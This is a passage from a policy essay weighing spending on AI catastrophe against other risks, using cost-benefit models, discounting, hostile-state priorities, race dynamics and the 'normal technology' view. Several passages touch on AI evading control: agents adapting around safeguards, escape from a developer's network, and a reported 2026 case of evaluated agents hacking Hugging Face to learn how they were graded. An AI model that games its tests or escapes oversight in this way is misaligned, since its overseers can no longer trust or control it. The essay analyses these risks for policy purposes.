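Here, s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and δ is the remaining risk. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an average American.

Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

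| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In most of those runs, the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

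These percentages don't fit the inputs. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the main case is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to 158% of a year's GDP, more than two and a half times that value, and removes only two-thirds of the risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this version of the paper, from March 2025. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, but the model includes the cost of only one of the ten years of safety spending. With all ten years included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending 15.8% is justified at a risk of 10% rather than 1%.

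The correction doesn't affect the simpler calculation of $100,000 a person to avoid a 1% risk, but it shows how much the result of the fuller one depends on the effect of each dollar. In the main case, spending $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. That would save about 16,000 expected American lives, worth about $230 billion, which is less than the programme would cost. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes the same test because they assume that $400 billion would reduce the risk by twenty times as much, but neither figure for the reduction comes from a measurement.

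Small budgets are much easier to defend than large ones. The first researchers in a neglected field can usually take the most promising projects, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk. Their estimate rests partly on figures from 2020, and spending is probably higher now. But even a budget of $1 billion a year would need to save only about 70 American lives a year in expectation to justify its cost. A programme costing 1% of GDP, or nearly $300 billion, would need to save more than 20,000. A government that doubts whether safety research works therefore has good reason to fund some of it and find out before committing a share of GDP.

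Growiec and Prettner ask what society would pay for complete safety. In one of their cases, there is a 1% chance that humanity dies out as soon as AI takes over and a further 1% chance that a system which began well causes extinction 50 years later. They find that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. The answer depends on how much weight the future gets. If a safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, the payment is:

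- 96% of consumption at a discount rate of 0.2%
- 52% at 1%
- 25% at 3%
- 18% at 5%

The sums are so large partly because Growiec and Prettner assume that extinction would destroy a future of extraordinary wealth as well as the lives of people today. The sums are also what it would be worth paying for a guarantee against extinction, which nobody can offer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in safety research, but that follows only if research would remove a worthwhile part of the risk. Their calculation shows that a solution would be valuable, but doesn't establish that one is available at that price.

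### When there are several catastrophes to avert

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis* (2015) that even if a government had an effective programme for each major danger, it could go wrong by testing the programmes one by one and funding all that pass. This can happen when the programmes are large, because each one takes a noticeable share of national income, which makes people poorer and less willing to pay for the next.

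Suppose that averting either of two dangers alone is worth 20% of consumption and costs 18%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With the same assumption about risk aversion as in the dismal theorem example, averting both is worth 33.3%, not 40%. Paying 18% and then 18% of what remains costs 32.8%. Averting both therefore gains only half a percentage point, compared with two points for averting one, so the country does better to avert only one.

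The effect almost disappears for small programmes, which can be tested one at a time. CAISI's budget, for example, is too small to crowd out pandemic preparedness in this way. The result matters for proposals to spend several per cent of GDP on AI, because a finance ministry could not approve them without looking at similar claims for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

### How much the future counts

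Most of the calculations so far concern the next decade or two. For later dangers, the discount rate can decide everything. If the programme that saves 340,000 expected lives delivers its benefit in 100 years instead of ten, its present value is:

- $666 billion at 2%
- $251 billion at 3%
- $5.6 billion at 7%

American policy on this rate has changed twice in recent years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the main guidance on how agencies should analyse regulations, requires them to use both 3% and 7%. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explained that the lower rate reflects how savers trade present for future consumption, while the higher one reflects the return on private capital and suits projects that displace private investment. A 2023 revision set a default of 2%. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the budget office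 to restore the 2003 version, and it did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued against discounting people's welfare, because officials have no good reason to care less about an effect merely because it is remote in time. It makes sense to discount money, because a dollar invested today will grow. But at a 7% annual discount rate, one death now counts for as much as 868 deaths a century from now, and it is hard to see why the date alone should matter that much.

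Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, go further and count the people who would never be born. They argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. If the future could hold ten trillion people, a programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, a change too small for anyone to detect, would save ten million expected lives. At $14.2 million each, those lives would be worth $142 trillion, or almost five years of American output.

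When the stakes are vast, even tiny probabilities can determine every decision. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think its argument for reducing risk "overshoots" as a guide for governments. It would justify high taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

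Counting only living citizens avoids the problem because it limits the stakes. If only living Americans count, the same one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $4.8 billion and a one-in-a-billion reduction is worth $4.8 million, so an extremely unlikely disaster can justify modest spending but not the whole budget.

Shulman and Thornley would still count concern for the future, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Some longtermists object that this concedes too much. Many ordinary moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad, and few voters find a cost-benefit ratio inspiring. There is some evidence that opinion can change. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with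 a disaster that killed nearly everyone, and the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

### When nobody knows the probability

A government may reasonably refuse to use a number it doesn't believe. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, as ABC News reported in *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency believed that comparing those values with the costs of controls implied more certainty than was justified. It still estimates how much pollution each rule prevents. If decades of health records are too uncertain a basis for putting a dollar value on cleaner air, then estimates for AI catastrophe are far too uncertain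 to use this way.

But the agency still has to choose how strict a rule should be if it leaves out the number, and a benefit is easy to overlook when only the cost has been given a monetary value. Uncertainty can also be a reason for more protection.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends a limited form of precaution in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). The book recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein would use it only where experts can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. He had earlier criticised broader versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that precautions create dangers of their own, so a rule against all serious risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

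AI seems to meet the first two conditions. Testing models and funding research would probably meet the third, since they cost little by government standards, but a long halt to AI development might not. Maximin supports even a cheap measure only if it improves the worst possible outcome. If a catastrophe could still happen after the government funded research, the worst outcome would be the same with or without the research, and maximin would give no reason to fund it. A government that funds research because it might help is weighing probabilities again, even if only roughly.

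Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a precautionary duty under international law to regulate AI because it may threaten human life, even without scientific agreement on the probability. They acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is disputed. A finance ministry under such a duty would still have to decide how much to spend.

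### The benefits a government might give up

Safety measures can also have downsides that don't appear in a budget. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, an American law professor, argued against banning or heavily regulating AI research. He said a ban would be hard to enforce worldwide and would delay a technology that could bring large benefits, including help with other dangers. He wanted the government to support research into making AI friendly to humans instead. His objection to slowing AI down is compatible with spending much more on safety.

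In slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025) considers how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for growth of 10% a year. The answer is 33% under log utility, a mathematical form of preferences in which getting richer stays fairly attractive. It falls to 2% or less with more aversion to risk, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption and would rather have more years of life. But if AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious would accept a risk of about 25%, since it makes little difference to a person whether they die of cancer or because of AI.

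Growiec and Prettner also find that the acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, a society with log utility would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With the somewhat greater risk aversion that they consider realistic, it would accept only 0.28%. They doubt that medical benefits would change the balance, because AI might increase other dangers as well as reduce them, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

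The value of a statistical life applies to delay too. About three million Americans die each year. Suppose, optimistically, that advanced AI would eventually halve that number. Postponing it by a year would then lead to 1.5 million additional deaths, as many as the country would expect to prevent by cutting everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.44 percentage points. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would make the delay look less harmful. Even so, an advocate of a one-year pause would have to argue that it removes a substantial amount of risk, while an advocate of spending another $28 million on testing would have to argue only that it would save two lives in expectation.

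## The case for putting hostile states first

Many defence officials and politicians think a state's first duty is to protect the country from enemies. They think an expected-loss calculation misses something when it counts a death from a rival's missile the same as a death from an asteroid, because enemies, unlike natural disasters, adapt and exploit neglect. They also argue that intelligence agencies can observe what enemies are capable of, and that deterrence fails if a country stops maintaining it. The AI catastrophe they worry about most is losing the lead to China.

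The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) sets out much of this view. Its list of aims starts with the country's "continued survival and safety", followed by protection from military attack and hostile foreign influence. The administration argues that earlier strategies tried to cover too much, and that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". Among its core interests abroad, it includes American technology and standards leading the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

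### How an enemy differs from an asteroid

The best argument for the "first duty" premise is that a conquered country loses not only lives but also the power to make its own decisions, including decisions about pandemics and floods. But this only justifies giving priority to enemies who could end the country's independence, and the strategy's list of hostile influences extends to drug trafficking and unfair trade. The argument also applies to an AI system that could take control of a country, since that would end its independence too. A duty to protect people doesn't put enemies first either. Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, roughly twice as many as died in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam combined.

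The premise about adaptation is stronger. An enemy may well attack a port because nobody guards it, whereas an asteroid is no more likely to hit a country that has stopped looking for it. Suppose nine out of ten past attacks were on port A. An official who relied on that record and sent every guard to port A would make port B the better target. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to what an enemy will do next. Adaptation also makes defence less valuable than it looks, because guarding port A may only move the attack to port B.

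An AI system could also adapt to defences, as hostile states do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that an AI agent outside human control could copy the tactics of North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. A system that looks for ways around its safeguards is more like an enemy than a natural hazard, so anyone who ranks hostile states highly because they adapt has the same reason to worry about losing control of AI.

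Observation has a mixed record as a guide to threats from hostile states. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The photographs corrected the mistake, but only after the fear had influenced an election. AI is harder to observe than missiles, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software inside it. American officials can also learn more about a model developed in California than about one developed in China, because they can ask the Californian developer for access. So if a threat deserves priority because officials can observe it, American laboratories should be near the top of the list.

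The premise about deterrence explains why defence budgets are so steady. A country that leaves its missiles unmanned for a year might give a rival an opportunity it has wanted for decades, whereas stopping the search for asteroids for a year doesn't change the chance that a country-destroying one arrives in that year, which is about 1 in 100,000. In the strategy's words, "strength is the best deterrent". However, years without an attack don't prove that deterrence works, because the rival may never have meant to attack. The argument also supports keeping a deterrent, but it doesn't show that the last billion dollars spent on it does more good than it would elsewhere. Multiplying the proposed $28 million budget of CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI models, by ten would cost 0.7% of what the Senate's draft bill provides for missile defence, and it is hard to believe that deterrence depends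 on that 0.7%.

### Treating one per cent as a certainty

In the autumn of 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In Cheney's view, the government should act without waiting for firm evidence.

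The doctrine of treating a 1% chance of attack as a certainty overstates the expected loss a hundredfold. Suppose a bomb would kill 100,000 people. A 1% chance of that gives an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, worth $14.2 billion at the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, which already justifies a large effort. Treating the attack as certain raises the figure to $1.42 trillion, which could justify a response that causes more deaths than it can be expected to prevent.

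On a more sensible reading, an unlikely threat can still deserve priority when an enemy may already be at work. Investigating a lead that has a 1% chance of being real takes little effort, and a plot moves forward while officials wait for proof.

But the same reasoning applies, with or without an enemy, to any enormous harm where useful action is possible and delay is harmful. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein noted how closely the doctrine resembles the precautionary principle that environmentalists apply to climate change. Someone who applied it to AI would have to treat a 1% risk of human extinction, the figure in Jones's main case, as a certainty. Few people who put hostile states first accept that, so they need another reason to limit the doctrine to enemies.

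Acting on the doctrine can also lead to disaster. Suskind argued that it helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the government had warned about, and nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis died. The doctrine also gives officials no way to choose when two dangers call for opposite responses, because they must treat both as certain. Slowing AI development, for example, might prevent an accident but help China take the lead, while speeding it up might do the reverse.

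### What counter-terrorism spending would have to achieve

American spending on counter-terrorism after 2001 is a good test of whether having an enemy leads governments to overspend, because two critics, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, analyzed the figures. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they calculated that the United States had spent over $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after the September 11 attacks, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By the end of that decade, the increase was about $75 billion a year.

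Mueller and Stewart asked how many attacks this money would have to prevent to be worth spending. They assumed that the new measures removed 45% of the losses that terrorists would otherwise cause, which they considered generous. The money then breaks even if those losses would have been $75 billion ÷ 0.45, or about $167 billion a year. The number of attacks this represents depends on their size:

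| Type of attack | Assumed loss from each | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667, or more than four a day |
| London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.83, or five every six years |
| Nuclear bomb in a large city | $5 trillion | 0.033, or one every 30 years |

They also estimated that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million, based on deaths since 1970. They concluded that the extra spending was excessive and that officials had focused on worst cases and neglected how unlikely those cases were.

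The last row shows how the one percent doctrine changes the estimated value of security measures. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 1% a year, measures that remove 45% of that risk are worth $22.5 billion, less than a third of their cost. If officials treat the attack as certain, the same measures are worth $2.25 trillion, or 30 times their cost.

Mueller and Stewart's method partly allows for the possibility that attacks were rare because the spending worked, since they consider how many attacks there would have been without the new measures. For the money to have been well spent, terrorists would otherwise have had to carry out something like a September 11 nearly every year, or a mixture of attacks that did as much damage. That is possible, but the record before 2001 doesn't suggest it.

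Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox made a more technical objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Terrorists choose targets using their own information, including what they can learn about the defences, so an analyst who treats the probability of an attack as a fixed number may send guards to the wrong places. This is a serious problem for deciding which targets to guard, but it matters less for a break-even calculation, which only works out how much terrorism there would have to be to justify the spending, without predicting how much there will be.

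Others argue that direct losses are too narrow a measure, because a large attack spreads fear and can start wars. Counting these effects changes the result considerably. If another September 11 led to $2 trillion of war spending on top of $200 billion in direct losses, the security measures would break even at one such attack every 13 years. Mueller and Stewart would answer that governments choose how to react, and that restraint has often proved politically acceptable. A finance ministry that expects its politicians to overreact might still include the cost of the overreaction.

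The result does not apply to rival states with nuclear weapons. These states could kill thousands of times as many people as a car bomb, so even a tiny cut in the risk of a strike can justify a large defence budget. The method still applies to them. Having an enemy is a reason to estimate the risk differently, but the spending must still prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

### Would losing the lead in AI be a catastrophe?

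The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the winner will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Annual Threat Assessment of 2026 likewise treats AI mainly as a competition with China.

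President Trump took the same position in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the next day Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would help to address the risks. In November, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want rules that left the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

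Trump then told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Accounts differ on his next sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". Either wording would rule out international control, but only the first would leave room for strict American rules. The administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, and its website lists "Lead the World in SI" first in a menu of top priorities, above the economy and national security, as shown on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026).

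Whether coming second in AI would be a catastrophe depends on what the leader could do with its lead. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but the United States lost prestige, not its independence, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. If AI is like these technologies, coming second would mean lower exports, less influence over standards and a weaker army, which are serious losses but well short of a catastrophe.

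Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find all of a rival's nuclear submarines, or make a missile shield that works, so that the rival could no longer retaliate. A state with much more capable AI than any other might also speed up all its military research at once and gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power. If China did this, an authoritarian government could become permanently dominant.

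This stronger claim weakens the case for putting loss of control lower on the list. AI that could overturn the nuclear balance would have to be extraordinarily capable, which would also make it extraordinarily dangerous if it escaped control. A sceptic who thinks such systems are decades away can dismiss both dangers. It is much harder to believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to let China rule the world but will be easy for its builders to control.

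### Why racing might cause the accident

Testing a model, or delaying it until researchers understand its behaviour, gives competitors time to get ahead. Critics therefore argue that treating AI as a contest between states raises the risk of an accident for everyone.

For example, suppose two equally advanced countries can each be cautious or rush. The chance of a catastrophic accident is 2% if both are cautious and 10% if either rushes. A country that rushes alone wins the race, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Our country values winning at 100, losing to the rival at 40 and an accident at 0, so an even chance of winning is worth 70 if there is no accident.

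| What the two countries do | Chance of an accident | Value to our country |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 2% | 0.98 × 70 = 68.6 |
| Only we rush | 10% | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| Only the rival rushes | 10% | 0.90 × 40 = 36 |
| Both rush | 10% | 0.90 × 70 = 63 |

Each country scores higher by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and score 63, although each would have scored 68.6 if both had been careful.

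People who put hostile states first can also cite the table. If we are cautious and the rival isn't, the chance of an accident is still 10%, and we lose as well. Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of an accident very seriously, but they argue against a voluntary pause because one country's caution doesn't bind its rival. Military planners want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

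The reply is strong against one country holding back alone but weaker against an agreement that both sides can check. If rushing carried an accident risk above about 31%, our country would prefer caution as long as it could be sure the rival was cautious too. The same is true at a 10% risk if losing to the rival is worth 90 instead of 40. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a more general model of competing AI teams, likewise found that the danger rises as the teams become more hostile to each other's success. So leaders who describe second place as a catastrophe may be making an accident more likely, because they make a larger risk seem worth taking.

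Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high.

The example leaves out two things that could change the result. First, a rival may be well behind and catching up partly by copying the leader, in which case slowing the leader also slows the rival. Second, some safety work helps a government compete. The Action Plan's recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because the armed forces can't easily use a system whose behaviour they can't predict. A racing government therefore has a reason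 to fund work on reliability, but not to delay a system that seems reliable enough to deploy.

China's position is also more complicated than the idea of a race implies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called at the Shenzhen summit for countries to cooperate on AI safety. The call doesn't commit China to anything and may be meant to slow the United States down. But if the American government refuses to discuss limits, it will not find out whether China would accept limits that inspectors could check.

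### Deterring dangerous AI with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes managing the danger of an AI race with the tools that governments already use against enemies. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary pause, but they also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

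Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a model, for instance by corrupting its data or making chips fail.
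3. An open cyberattack disables a data centre or its power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the site.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal covers accidents as well as aggression. A rival that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project without working out which outcome is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because data centres are hard to defend. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

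They want to make the standoff safer by having states agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, because the threat of sabotage would not restrain them. In case of a war over Taiwan, they want more chips made at home.

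The main problem is that MAIM depends on the less violent steps remaining available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could carry out its threat only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Governments have strong reasons to encourage that resistance. The Action Plan calls for data centres for military and intelligence work to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better security to stop terrorists from stealing models. Security that keeps out thieves will also keep out many saboteurs, and a rival would then have to either accept the project or bomb a nuclear power.

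### Which AI dangers come first

A government that puts hostile states first will still do something about AI, but it will start with the dangers that have an enemy in them. The Action Plan shows the pattern:

| Danger | What the plan recommends | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| China obtains advanced chips | Tighter export controls and checks on where chips are | Legal restrictions, with pressure on allies to match them |
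| Someone orders the ingredients of a pathogen | Screening of customers and DNA orders | A condition of federal research funding, with enforcement |
| AI helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Tests of the most capable models | In partnership with developers |
| Foreign AI systems contain hidden "backdoors" | Tests of rivals' models | A task for CAISI |
| AI systems behave unpredictably | Research on control and interpretability, and a hackathon | Research programme |

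The plan's firmest measures concern enemies and criminals. For unpredictable systems, it proposes research but places no duty on the companies that build them, though it predates the administration's 2026 arrangements for checking models before release. CAISI's instructions follow the same order of priority and, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), list much the same misuse risks as its budget plan. Export controls have continued to tighten, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that the Shenzhen speech came days after Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

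Some of this work also helps against accidents. A model that can break into a well-defended network for a terrorist might also be able to escape from its developer's network, so testing for the ability to break in gives some warning of an escape. But testers looking for misuse check what a model can do when a person tells it to. To judge the risk of an accident, they would also need to know what it does unasked and whether its developer could stop it.

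The Action Plan's reason for testing American models is that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its own systems are probably "a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. The same lead means that the first system capable of escaping its developer's control, if one is ever built, will probably be American. An accident could therefore happen in the laboratory that built it before any adversary had caught up enough to misuse the same capability.

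## The case for proven harms first and for preparing for what disasters share

Both cases so far rest partly on guesses. An economist calculating expected loss must guess how likely a catastrophe is, and a defence planner must guess what a rival intends. Other researchers, officials and critics would rather not base budgets on guesses about events that have never happened. Some would deal first with harms that are already occurring. Others would pay for things that help in many emergencies, such as generators and trained responders, so that less depends on predicting which will come.

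### Harms with a death toll

By one estimate, heat killed more than 60,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Floods kill thousands more, and all of these harms will almost certainly continue.

Officials can also find out whether spending on proven harms works. About 15,000 people died in the French heatwave of August 2003, and the government then set up a system of warnings and emergency plans. Another heatwave in July 2006 caused about 2,000 deaths, compared with the roughly 6,400 that researchers would have expected from the temperatures. The plans may not explain the whole difference, since people had also learned from 2003. Still, a health ministry could use the result to decide what to fund next, while a ministry that funds research on loss of control of AI has no comparable figures to use.

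Money spent on an uncertain danger can't save lives elsewhere. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has estimated that malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000. If the $28 million proposed for CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI systems, went to nets instead, it would save about 5,600 people a year. To save as many lives in expectation, CAISI would have to lower the yearly chance of human extinction by about 1 in 1.4 million (5,600 ÷ 8 billion). People who trust expected-loss reasoning would consider that a small reduction to ask for, but those who put proven harms first would answer that nobody can show whether CAISI achieves it, whereas researchers have tested nets in randomised trials.

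But a government that waits for proof will miss rare disasters. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being absent from 50 years of records. Some rare disasters do more harm than frequent ones. Covid-19 killed more Americans than seasonal flu had in the previous 20 years.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for applying this thinking to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They don't mean that AI is harmless, and in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody predicted.

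Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument with the delay between inventing a technology and using it widely. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand good performance on minor tasks before they trust AI with major ones. They conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that governments therefore have many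 chances to step in.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. By contrast, more measurement would not settle whether a nuclear war will break out in the next decade, because that depends on decisions people have not yet made.

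This is a good reason to fund research before expensive protection, but not to treat the danger as smaller in the meantime. A 2% chance of an impact is equally worrying whether the uncertainty comes from poor measurements or from chance. Research also helps only if the answer arrives in time, and AI researchers don't know how long they have, whereas astronomers knew they had until 2032.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject budgets based on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model on which to base them. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, then discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and damage to the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Some of these harms are well documented, but others are also predictions, and AI's social effects have been hard to predict. In their 2025 guide, they note that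 a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not happened, while the harm that chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers.

They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put the main defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing use from a fraudulent one, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. They argue that such defences would also help against an AI system acting on its own.

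The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that such restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They pointed out that the United States tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, before it became the basis of online banking. They added that society coped with early computer worms through better software and rewards for people who reported flaws, though they admitted that this was a rough period in which a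 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites.

A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix the software used by hospitals and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders this time, but they object to making restriction the main defence.

In 2026, OpenAI's own tests produced evidence against part of Kapoor and Narayanan's theory. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test graded them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses this and similar cases. Slow adoption did not prevent the harm, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents, before any hospital or bank had trusted them with an important task. But better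 security at Hugging Face would have helped whether the attackers were people or AI agents, as the theory predicts.

The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) summarises four layers of defence from the same essay: aligning systems with human intentions, controlling them through isolation and monitoring, using AI to defend its likely targets, and planning for recovery. Developers can apply the first two before anyone outside the company uses the system, so even a government that regards AI as a normal technology would have reason to examine what happens inside the laboratory.

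Incidents like these also bear on the objection that proof of an unprecedented danger may come too late. The agents' behavior served as a warning without causing a catastrophe, which is encouraging for anyone who wants evidence first. But waiting for evidence works only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law, hire inspectors and learn to inspect. It can wait if clear evidence will appear five years before the worst danger, but if the evidence will appear only one year before, the government has to start two years before the evidence is clear.

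### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

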